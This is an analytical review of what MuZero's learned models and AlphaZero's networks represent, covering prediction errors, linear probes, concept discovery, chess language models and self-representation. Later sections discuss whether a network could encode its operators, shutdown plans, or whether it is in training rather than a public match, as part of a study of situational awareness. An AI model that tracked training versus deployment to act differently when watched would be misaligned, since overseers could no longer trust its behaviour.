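Drift would matter little if MuZero's predictions stayed right. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the predictions directly. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently, and 20 on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. (Their appendix lists only ten random seeds for Breakout.) For a sequence of $H$ actions, they compared the rewards that the model predicted, $r$, with the rewards that the real environment gave, $u$:

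$$\text{error} = \Big|\sum_{k=1}^{H}\gamma^{k-1}\big(u_{t+k}-r_t^k\big)\Big|$$

The first test used the actions the agent itself would choose. Errors were close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily with length, up to the longest sequences used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). So the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data.

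The researchers then tried every possible action sequence, eight steps long in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the error.

They also saved each agent at several stages of training and used the model from each stage to evaluate the policies from the others. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies, including ones that played better. If a model doesn't rate a better policy higher, searching deeper in the model won't find that policy. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for different policies to earn different rewards.

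Finally, He and colleagues tested whether the model could support what they call free search. They replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions, and the value network's estimates with random play inside the model. Free search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with the real simulator. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

This test is harsher than MuZero's normal conditions. In Lunar Lander, the imagined play could run for 128 steps, while training had covered ten. But the problem remained when the search used the policy prior again. Planning with the learned model then beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than planning with the real simulator did. In Breakout, planning with the learned model never beat the prior.

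The prior directs the search toward promising moves, as it does in AlphaZero, and in MuZero it also seems to keep the search among actions for which the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, early in training, He and colleagues found that the imagined sequences had smaller errors when the prior guided the search.

### Turning latent states back into pictures

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into the picture the agent saw, on five games: Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They trained it jointly with the rest of MuZero, so its errors also shaped the latent states. The pictures therefore show what a latent state can carry when the loss includes a reconstruction term, not what plain MuZero keeps.

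| Game | Picture from an encoded state | Picture after imagined steps |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | Stones correct | Good for a few steps, blurry by 20 |
| Gomoku | Mostly correct, with some blurry stones in the wrong places | Good for a few steps, blurry by 20 |
| Breakout | Outlines mostly right, ball missing | Score, paddle and bricks blur |
| Ms. Pacman | Outlines mostly right, moving characters unclear | Score, Pacman and ghosts blur |
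| Pong | Ball visible but blurry | Score and ball blur |

The decoder also did worse on situations from the start of training, which the finished agent rarely encountered. It drew stones in the wrong places and blurred or left out many of Breakout's bricks.

We'd expect blurred scores from a model that only has to get values right, because points already scored don't change how many the agent can still win. The missing ball is harder to explain this way, since the Breakout agent averaged 359 points, which it could hardly do without some information about the ball. More likely, the decoder omits the ball because it covers so few pixels that leaving it out adds little to the decoder's error. If so, the latent state can still hold the ball's position even when the decoded image doesn't show it.

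Picture quality also had little to do with playing strength. Guei and colleagues varied the weight of the decoder's error in Breakout, and the pictures ranged from mostly wrong to fairly clear. The average score stayed between 331 and 384 with no clear trend, and an agent with the lowest weight, whose pictures were mostly wrong, scored highest.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, came closer to showing what plain MuZero keeps. They also trained a decoder, but they prevented its errors from changing the latent states. They looked at Chaser and Climber, two games with randomly generated levels. In Chaser, the latent state for the current moment held the precise position of the player's character, but after several imagined steps the latent state no longer held it precisely. When they let the decoder's errors shape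 the latent states, the model kept track of the character.

The character's position matters for the reward, so a value-equivalent model should keep it. Based on a few example pictures, Anand and colleagues suggest that in complex games, rewards alone may not be enough for a model to learn even the dynamics that the task depends on.

Unlike MuZero, IRIS and DIAMOND learn to predict observations. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained linear probes on both models in Breakout and Pong. The probes recovered object positions and scores, the kinds of detail that blurred or vanished in the MuZero pictures. When Zhang shifted the internal states along the directions the probes had found, the models' predictions changed accordingly, which is evidence that the models use this information. Part of the difference from MuZero may come from the method, since a probe trained to find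 the ball's position can't leave the ball out, as a decoder can.

### How search makes up for the errors

MuZero plays well despite these errors partly because its search averages over many imagined situations. Suppose each simulation through move $i$ returns the move's true value $\mu_i$ plus an error $\delta_{i,t}$. After $n_i$ simulations the average is

$$Q_i = \mu_i + \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,t}$$

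and errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that averaging the values over 15 or 30 imagined steps gave much smaller errors than single estimates. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors tended to have the same sign, but they stayed within a narrow range. An error that is equal for every move does no harm, since it doesn't change which move looks best. The researchers argue that the search still converges on the best move if the average error shrinks to zero. They infer the shrinkage from their measurements and don't prove it.

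The predicted values also remain accurate in situations that can't occur in a real game. In one Gomoku search, Black had already won, but the search continued and simulated White completing five in a row. The decoded board was blurry, but the predicted value still favoured Black. Over 500 games, the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten simulated steps past the end of the game.

Averaging can't compensate for a model that is too inaccurate. More simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but scores in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations.

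*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measures how much MuZero gains from search. It compares versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, 9×9 Go and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. On its scale, 0% is the score of an untrained agent and 100% is the score of the full MuZero.

| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
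|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead in training) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both of these and in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search comes during training, when it supplies better targets for the policy and leads the agent into more informative situations. By the end of training, the policy prior has learned most of what search found. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, where the scores without search in the final test were 56% and 33% respectively. When the researchers limited search to a depth of two steps during training, the policy prior was about as strong in most tasks, and reasonable even in Sokoban and Go.

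MuZero's success in most of these tasks therefore does not prove that its model is accurate many steps ahead. He et al. suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the network a better way to represent values and policies, and that it is less useful for looking ahead.

### When the agent does something different

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action and ignores the policy prior. Scores fell sharply, even when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator. The simulator predicts every next state correctly, so the errors must have come from the value estimates, which were poor for situations the agent would rarely choose to enter. AlphaZero also relies on learned value estimates, so it may share this weakness even though it has the correct rules.

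Agents also struggled in unfamiliar mazes. The researchers trained them on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Ms. Pacman and tested them on others. When agents searched with the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and fell sharply beyond that. Searching with the real simulator helped somewhat more, but scores levelled off well below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes.

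A model that is reliable only for situations close to those the agent usually plays is a poor guide to the results of very different behavior, even within the same game. Suppose the agent has hardly ever sacrificed a queen, and consider the chess position in which White can force mate by giving up the queen on e8. AlphaZero would still detect the mate once a simulation reached it, because its search uses the coded rules of chess. MuZero has to rely on what $g$ and $f$ learned from games in which such sacrifices were rare. If they predict only that White has lost a queen, running more simulations may not reveal the mate.

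MuZero can still learn the move by playing it. Its moves in training are partly random, so it may occasionally sacrifice the queen, and the real result then becomes training data. An agent with such a model may get so strong by finding small improvements on what it already does and trying them in the real game, which extends the region where its model is accurate. It can't extend that region to actions it never tries.

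### Whether larger or better-trained models would do better

These results may reflect the use of weak models. The Cart Pole agents of He and colleagues had latent states of eight numbers, compared with 16,384 in DeepMind's chess agent. DeepMind's Go agent also kept playing better as its search time increased far beyond that used in training, which would be surprising if its model became inaccurate after a few steps.

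That result counts in favour of larger models, but the policy prior guided those searches too, so the result doesn't show that the model was accurate for unusual moves. Size may not be the main factor. More search also helped Guei and colleagues' small Go and Gomoku networks, but not their Breakout and Ms. Pacman networks, so the kind of game seems to matter as well.

Better evidence supports changing the training. Anand and colleagues gave MuZero extra training targets based on observations rather than rewards. They trained agents on 500 levels of each of 16 games and tested them on new levels, with scores scaled so that 1 is the maximum. Plain MuZero scored 0.50, and a similar agent without a model scored 0.36. MuZero's score rose to 0.57 when it also had to reconstruct images, to 0.63 when it had to pick out which future observation followed from the present one, and to 0.64 when it had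 to predict its own future latent states. The extra targets helped a great deal with 100 or more training levels but hardly at all with only ten.

The gains didn't extend to new tasks. On a benchmark with a simulated robot arm, MuZero trained on 45 tasks and succeeded 77.2% of the time on those, but only 17.7% on tasks it hadn't seen. With image reconstruction, the figures were 74.9% and 18.5%. Anand and colleagues suspect that the model over-represents whatever mattered in the training tasks. Another possible cause is that each new task has a new reward, which the agent must work out for itself.

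Hamrick and colleagues found that training MuZero to reconstruct observations made its model slightly more accurate without changing its overall behaviour. With image inputs, TD-MPC2's imagined states drifted badly from the encoded states, even though it is trained to keep the two close.

*Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* gives a theoretical reason to think that MuZero's training targets aren't always the obstacle. It proves that a MuZero-style algorithm, which learns only by predicting costs, finds a nearly optimal controller for a class of linear systems. The controller's gap from optimal shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of data.

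The proof holds only under conditions that MuZero often doesn't meet. Every part of the state must eventually affect the cost, which isn't true of the lamp in the first corridor. The data must also come from random actions that push the system in every direction. MuZero learns mostly from its own play, so it has little data about the situations its policy avoids, and a larger network doesn't change that.

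## What probes found in AlphaZero and what they could not find

AlphaZero's search already has the rules of chess, so the network only has to learn how to judge a position and which moves deserve attention. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network, which never trained on human games, does this with ideas like those human players use. The researchers included Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. Their longer 2021 preprint of the same title gives much of the detail.

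### How the probes worked

The chess network has 20 main layers, each of which outputs 16,384 numbers called activations. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero for a million steps, saved copies of the network (*checkpoints*) along the way, and trained separate probes for each layer of each checkpoint.

They defined a *concept* as any function that turns the network's input into a number. In the position where White can sacrifice the queen on e8, "can the player to move give check?" has the value 1 and "does the player to move have two bishops?" has the value 0. They took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which has separate scores for features such as material (the pieces each side has), mobility and king safety. They wrote another 116, including concepts for forks, pins and pawn structure.

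The probe for a concept predicts its value from the activations $\mathbf{z}^l$ of layer $l$:

$$\hat{c} = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^l + b$$

Training adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ to minimize the prediction error plus a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe turns the sum into a probability. AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed. The probe has to be this simple because a more powerful one could compute the concept from the positions of the pieces, even if the network hadn't.

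The researchers tested every checkpoint on the same positions, which came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. They scored numerical concepts by $R^2$ and yes-or-no concepts by accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1.

A probe can score highly for a concept the network has not learned, so the researchers made three comparisons. They trained probes on the raw input and on the activations of an untrained network, and they trained others to predict random numbers instead of a concept. For example, a probe can read the number of pieces on each side from the raw input, so reading it from layer 10 is not evidence of what AlphaZero has learned.

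### What the probes could read

| Concept | How well a probe could read it |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's overall score for the position | $R^2$ above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 training steps onwards |
| Can a side capture the other's queen? | High accuracy, rising over the first layers |
| Could the opponent give checkmate in one move, if it were their turn? | High accuracy, rising through the whole network |
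| Stockfish's score for threats | Fairly low, with a peak in the early layers |
| Stockfish's score for material | A peak in the early layers, then a sharp drop in well-trained networks |
| Number of pawns on the same colour of square as the player's bishop | Low even at its best |
| Random numbers | Zero everywhere |

Probes scored near zero on a few concepts at every layer. Most of these concepts involved pawns, and the method may partly explain the failures. A side can have up to eight pawns spread across the board, and a probe limited to a few activations can't capture them all.

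The drop for material could mean that the information became harder for a linear probe to read, or that the network used it for something else and then discarded it. In either case, someone who probed only the last layer would underestimate how well AlphaZero represents material.

The checkmate concept requires the network to consider a move that hasn't been played yet. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself, not only the search, looks at least one move ahead. Their concepts don't test for much more than that. The mate that starts with the queen sacrifice takes two White moves, and no concept on the list covers it.

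"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" found more evidence of looking ahead in the probes' mistakes. Among the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was most wrong, there were 12 where it rated White's chances well above Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The paper's explanation is that Stockfish automatically searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account. If this is right, the probe was picking up information about the capture that AlphaZero's network represents and Stockfish's score leaves out.

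### Material first, king safety later

Many concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 training steps, after which scores rose quickly. To see how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the network's value output $v$ from the concepts alone:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh\big(w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_Nc_N + b\big)$$

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the same range as the value. In the first version, the concepts were the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 steps, the weights had come close to the values beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

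In the second version, the concepts were six of Stockfish's broader scores. Material and space (room for the pieces behind one's own lines) were the first to help predict the value, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to matter only after 8,000 steps, and their weights grew substantially from 32,000 steps onward. Imbalance, which compares the two sides' mixes of pieces, never mattered much.

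Kramnik came to a similar conclusion by watching games between checkpoints, before he had seen the other results. He judged that the network understood material crudely at 16,000 training steps and solidly by 32,000. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games between the two. He thought the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety. His agreement with the other results makes the order of learning more believable, though the exact timing depends on the training settings.

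The weights in this equation are limited evidence of how the network works, because ordinary code computes the concepts from the position and the regression does not use the network's activations. Any program that evaluates chess positions well will tend to prefer the side with more material, however it arrives at its evaluation.

### Readable information may go unused

McGrath and colleagues say that methods like theirs show "correlation and not causation". A probe may be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept in the test positions. Even if the network represents the concept itself, it may not use that representation to choose moves.

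The obvious remedy is to change a concept and see whether the output changes, but it is hard to change one concept without changing others. In the preprint's example, a queen shields its own king from attack. Removing the queen so that it can't be captured also puts the king in check and changes many other concepts. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but it can put the network into a state that no real position would produce, and the later layers may then output nonsense.

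A recent experiment on another chess network shows that the information a probe can read from a network can differ greatly from the information the network uses. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, which predicts human players' moves from the position and both players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength. The researchers collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. It chose the best move 14.4% of the time at settings below 1200, compared with 89.4% at 1800 to 1999.

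Probes for 172 chess concepts averaged about 96% accuracy and barely changed with the rating setting. Information about a threat was therefore just as readable whether or not Maia-2's move dealt with it. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which converts activations into moves, and Maia-2's accuracy at the lowest setting rose to 82.8%, which shows that the activations already contained enough information to find the better move.

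Maia-2 is trained to copy weak players' mistakes, which could explain why it doesn't use everything it encodes. AlphaZero isn't trained to do this, so the gap between what it encodes and what it uses is probably smaller. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) also provides some direct evidence that AlphaZero uses its concepts. It found directions in activation space that correspond to labelled concepts, and strengthening one of these directions made AlphaZero's moves fit the concept better.

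### Why the probes could not have found an operator

The probes found nothing about operators, training or shutdown, but none of them looked for such information, so this isn't evidence that the network lacks it. McGrath and colleagues defined concepts as functions of the input. The input holds only recent positions and a few details of the game, such as castling rights and move counters, so any concept that fits this definition is a fact about a chess game.

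Eight of their own concepts don't quite fit the definition. Each records whether the human player captured on a particular square on the next move, which the input doesn't determine, because two people can choose different moves in the same position. But these concepts are still about what happens on the board.

Probes can only detect concepts that vary between examples, so adding one such as "an operator can switch this program off" wouldn't help. Because it is true in every position, a probe could get a perfect score by always outputting yes, regardless of the activations. It would score equally well on the raw input and on an untrained network.

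To test for something that does vary, researchers could label each game as training or a public match. How the network works limits what a probe for that label could find, which is a stronger argument than the lack of probe findings.

### From the input to the activations

Once training has finished, the weights $\theta$ are fixed and each layer's activations are a function of the input alone:

$$\mathbf{z}^l = F^{\,l}_\theta(\mathbf{z}^0)$$

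Here $\mathbf{z}^0$ is the input and $F^{\,l}_\theta$ is everything the network computes up to layer $l$. The network has no other input and keeps no memory between evaluations. Suppose AlphaZero evaluates the queen-sacrifice position on two evenings, with the same history and counters. On the first evening its operators plan to keep it running, and on the second they plan to delete it. The two inputs are identical, so the 16,384 activations in each layer are identical too, and no probe could tell the evenings apart.

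The general version of this argument uses *mutual information*, written $I$, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $W$ be any fact about the outside world. With the weights fixed,

$$I(W;\mathbf{z}^l) \le I(W;\mathbf{z}^0)$$

so the activations can't hold more information about $W$ than the input does. This is a case of the data processing inequality. McGrath and colleagues discuss it because it seems to make probing pointless, since everything a probe could find is already in the input. Their answer is that the layers put the information into a form that a simple probe can read. The network can make a buried fact easy to find, but it can't supply a fact that was never in the input.

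If $W$ is independent of the board, the right-hand side is zero and so is the left. But the activations can carry information about $W$ if the board does. For example, AlphaZero chooses moves partly at random only in training, for the first 30 moves of each game (counting both sides' moves). Training games will therefore tend to have more unusual openings, and a probe might distinguish them from match games with better than chance accuracy.

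A successful probe would also need careful interpretation. If the operators shut the program down whenever it lost, a probe trained to predict shutdown would do well in lost positions by reading the network's low estimate of the result. The activations would carry information about shutdown even though the network had learned nothing about shutdown itself.

The argument also applies to the search, except that the size of the search tree reflects something outside the game, namely how many simulations the operators chose to run. A search with 80,000 simulations builds a much larger tree than one with 800. But the network never receives the tree. It evaluates one position at a time, in the same way regardless of how many simulations are run.

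The same reasoning applies to MuZero's latent states, which is why they can't represent a lamp that affects nothing the agent observes.

### What the weights can hold

The weights, by contrast, can reflect how training went, because training shapes them. For example, McGrath and colleagues report that after a million steps, AlphaZero's policy prior still gives some probability to every possible first move, including the bad ones. They attribute this to training settings, which the operators chose, such as the added noise and the random choice of moves.

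Chance differences in training also affect how AlphaZero plays. The researchers trained it four times with different random starting weights and compared the networks' replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Two networks gave about 90% of their probability to bringing out a knight (the Berlin defence). The other two gave it less than 8% and preferred a pawn move. Players consider the two replies about equally good. Someone with all four networks could tell them apart from this position alone, even though the input contains no information about the training run.

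Such traces could also affect how a network responds to particular inputs. The researchers ended any training game that reached 512 moves, counting both sides' moves, and the network's input includes the move count. If training counts those games as draws, the network could learn to expect a draw as the count approaches 512. Its weights would then encode a consequence of a rule that the researchers made up. The concepts that McGrath and colleagues probed for don't include this expectation.

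Training leaves marks on AlphaZero's weights, but these may not represent the training any more than a tyre's wear represents the roads it has been on. The marks are the same for every position, so probes that compare positions within one network can't detect them. To look for them, researchers would have to compare networks with different training histories, or change the weights and see what happens.

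AlphaZero's network can't keep track of outside events that leave the board unchanged, because those events don't change its input. These probes don't address whether its weights contain fixed, general information about training.

### Looking for concepts without human labels

With probes, McGrath and colleagues could find only the concepts they had thought of. They also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using labels. One pattern in layer 3 counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, but most of the patterns in later layers remain unexplained and could contain something unexpected.

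Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of the 2023 preprint, went looking for it. They started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they ran the search and compared the line of play it chose with weaker lines it had considered. They then looked for a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in activation space along which the chosen line scored higher at every step:

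$$\min \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{+}_t \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{-}_t \ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^{+}_t$ and $\mathbf{z}^{-}_t$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the chosen line and of a weaker one. Minimising $\|\mathbf{v}\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, keeps most entries at zero. A vector of zeros satisfies the condition as written, so a working version needs some minimum gap between the two sides. The inequality reverses for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece.

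A similar procedure worked well on concepts that already had labels. Schut and colleagues found that, in one of the last layers, the inequalities held on new positions 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces are on the board, 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts.

Most of the unlabelled directions were useless, so the researchers filtered them. First they tested whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier checkpoint that rarely agreed with the final AlphaZero on positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they checked whether each remaining concept was easier to build from activations produced by AlphaZero's own games than from those produced by human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

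Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
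| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In total, the grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. The sample is tiny and the puzzles varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have got used to AlphaZero's strange moves rather than learned specific concepts, which is hard to rule out without a comparison group that studied other AlphaZero games.

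One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose.

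This may well be chess knowledge that no human had, but it is still about chess, and the method was unlikely to find anything else. The chosen line and the weaker line start from the same position in the same search, so anything in the activations that is the same for both lines cancels out of the inequality. The method would therefore miss a fixed feature that stood for "I am being trained", if AlphaZero had one. It does find what changes with the choice of moves, without needing a human to name it first, which makes it a much broader search than McGrath and colleagues' list.

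Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's ideas differ from people's partly because AlphaZero learns to play the best move, whereas human players can also take advantage of an opponent who is weak, tired or short of time.

### A chess model that estimates the players' skill

A chess network can learn facts about an opponent if its training data makes them useful. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million human games from Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character from the text of the moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

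Linear probes on the larger model identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a network with random weights. Karvonen also trained a probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the random network. Predicting the exact rating was harder, with an average error of 150 points, compared with 215 for a random network.

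Karvonen then tested whether the model uses this estimate. He averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak players, and added the difference to the model's activations as it played. In games that began with 20 random moves, the model's win rate against Stockfish's lowest level rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. In normal games, subtracting the difference cut the win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%. The improvement is stronger evidence than the decline, because few kinds of interference would make a model play better.

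The random openings probably explain why there was so much room to improve. They look like the work of bad players, and a model that predicts what comes next will continue with more bad moves. Karvonen's probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill.

This fits the argument from the input. The ratings weren't in the text, but the model could infer them from the moves, and doing so helped it predict the next move because strong and weak players continue differently. AlphaZero's training provides no such benefit, because both sides in its games use the same network. It also receives only the last eight positions, which contain less information about a player than 25 turns of moves do.

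Maia-2 gets information about people more directly, because its input includes the players' ratings. Its activations can therefore differ for two players with different ratings on the same board, while AlphaZero's cannot.

Karvonen's model differs from AlphaZero in its input, training target and data, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of human games. A closer test would be to train a skill probe on AlphaZero itself, using human games with known ratings. The probe might well beat guessing, since weak players reach different positions from strong ones. Finding out whether AlphaZero's network makes that difference easier to detect would require comparing the probe's score with that of a probe on the raw input.

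## Whether these agents represent themselves

Karvonen's chess model estimates how well the players play, and AlphaZero's network may hold similar information. But a network can hold facts about a player without representing itself as that player, and people mean at least four things by "representing itself". A woman playing White in a tournament has all four. She sees the board from White's side, so she has a *point of view*. She expects to answer a familiar opening in her usual way, which is *self-prediction*. She knows that she has ten minutes left and calculates badly when tired, which is *knowledge of her own resources and limits*. She also has *self-representation*, which means she represents herself as an object in the world. She knows that she is a person sitting in a chair and that the arbiter could send her home.

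AlphaZero and MuZero have a point of view, and they predict their own moves. The later programs KataGo and Leela Chess Zero, which share AlphaZero's basic design, have inputs or outputs that look like knowledge of their own resources. Nobody has shown that any of the four represents itself as an object, which situational awareness would require.

### A point of view in the input

AlphaZero's chess network receives its input as grids in a fixed order. For each recent position, Silver and colleagues use six grids for the pieces of the player about to move, one for each type of piece, and six for the opponent's. The program also turns the board to face the player about to move, so the network never has to compute which pieces are its own.

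In the position where White can sacrifice the queen by moving it to e8, the "own queen" grid marks e2. Once a simulation plays the sacrifice, the program evaluates the new position from Black's side, so the "own queen" grid marks Black's queen on b6. The value should be close to −1, because the player about to move is losing by force. The search code reverses the sign of this value before adding it to White's average. Within a single search, "own" therefore switches between White and Black at every imagined move, because it refers to the player about to move rather than to AlphaZero.

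The philosopher John Perry asked when a thinker needs a thought about itself. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. Sider points out in *Perry on the Essential Indexical* that Perry's beliefs must have changed, because he stopped following the trail. He already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Even the belief that John Perry was making a mess wouldn't have stopped him unless he also believed that he was John Perry. No name or description seems able to replace the word "I" here. Words like "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when, are called *indexicals*.

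Perry argued in *Thought without Representation* (1986) that an agent can act on information about itself without an "I". He imagined the people of Z-land, who never travel and never hear from anywhere else. When they see rain, they say "it is raining" and fetch their umbrellas. Their thought concerns Z-land, because rain in Z-land makes it true, but no part of the thought stands for Z-land. They don't need such a part, since they never deal with the weather elsewhere. If they started receiving weather reports from other places, they would have to keep track of which place each report was about.

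The same reasoning applies to the self. Someone who sees a ball flying towards her can duck without thinking about who is in danger, because she sees from the same body that she moves. The sugar trail was different because any shopper could have left it. So an agent needs to represent itself when it gets information about itself in a form that could equally be about something else.

AlphaZero is in the same position as the Z-landers, because a threat to the queen of the player about to move always appears in the same grids, and the network's outputs always concern that player's move. Ruth Millikan's *The Myth of the Essential Indexical*, a revised version of her 1990 reply to Perry and others, also separates action from indexicals. Millikan argues that the inner signs an agent needs in order to act, which represent its relations to the world, are not as such indexical. She also argues that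 a person's mental term for herself can't be an indexical. Perry and Millikan disagree about what a thought about oneself consists of, but neither gives a reason to think AlphaZero's input contains one.

In Atari games, the screen doesn't label the object that the player controls, so MuZero has to learn that its actions move the paddle in Breakout and the yellow character in Ms. Pacman. Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the network MuZero's last 32 actions along with the last 32 screen images, because an action in Atari may have no visible effect. Anand and colleagues found in the game Chaser that MuZero's latent state can include the character it controls.

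Within one game, the object the agent controls always looks the same, so the weights can permanently encode the connection between actions and that object, and the latent state doesn't have to mark it as the agent's. That would change in a game with four identical characters if the agent controlled a different one in each episode. The same picture would then call for different actions, and the agent would have to work out which character it controlled from how the characters moved. Even then, it would have identified a character in the game, not the program that plays it.

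### Predicting one's own moves

Both outputs of AlphaZero's network depend on AlphaZero as well as on chess, because their training targets come from its own searches and games. The prior therefore predicts what the search will do, and the value predicts the game's outcome if AlphaZero keeps playing as it does.

The best evidence that this counts as self-prediction comes from cases where chess alone can't explain the prediction. The four networks that McGrath and colleagues trained didn't all learn to prefer the same reply to the Ruy Lopez, and even someone who knew chess perfectly couldn't work out from that knowledge which of two equally good replies a particular network favours.

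Networks can also learn to predict the search's mistakes. According to KataGo's documentation, this can happen when the search keeps undervaluing a tactic. The training data fill up with games containing that mistake, and the network's prior for the correct move falls almost to zero. In one position, an older KataGo network gave the correct move a prior of 0.008%.

KataGo's networks have further outputs that predict KataGo's own later evaluations. These outputs are trained to predict weighted averages of the values that the search assigns over roughly the next 6, 16 and 50 turns. Some networks also represent parts of the coming game internally. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* found that Leela Chess Zero's policy network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible move sequences, including moves by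 Leela's own side.

All this makes it tempting to say that these programs have a model of themselves. However, the predictions concern moves, not a mover. After the queen sacrifice, the same policy output predicts Black's reply. If Stockfish is playing Black, AlphaZero's search still uses AlphaZero's own policy for Stockfish's moves. So the network makes no distinction between itself and anyone else who might be sitting at the board. (This objection doesn't apply to Atari, where MuZero has no opponent of this kind.)

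The value and policy outputs also become less specific to the agent as it improves. With perfect play on both sides, the value of a position is its true result, and the policy picks among the best moves. The outputs would then match those of a perfect chess reference book, except in the choice between equally good moves.

The network's predictions also don't adjust when the rest of the agent changes. If AlphaZero's operators cut its search from 800 simulations to eight, its moves would probably get worse, but the network's outputs for any given position would stay the same until someone retrained it. A human player who learned that she had five seconds per move would lower her expectations at once, because her prediction uses information about herself. AlphaZero's prediction is accurate only because training fitted it to one way of playing.

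The outputs contain information about the agent's habits that no description of chess contains, so these objections don't show that self-prediction is absent. But nothing in the outputs has to stand for the agent, for the reason Perry gave. The network uses the same weights to make predictions for whoever is about to move, so it never has to keep track of whose habits it is predicting.

### Information about resources and limits

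AlphaZero's and MuZero's networks receive no information about how long they can search, but KataGo's networks receive related information. In the forum thread *KataGo new run* (2020), KataGo's developer lightvector describes a small share of training games in which one side searched with more simulations per move than the other. To compensate, the side with more search started at a disadvantage, such as extra stones on the board for its opponent. A new input indicated whether the player about to move had the larger or smaller search.

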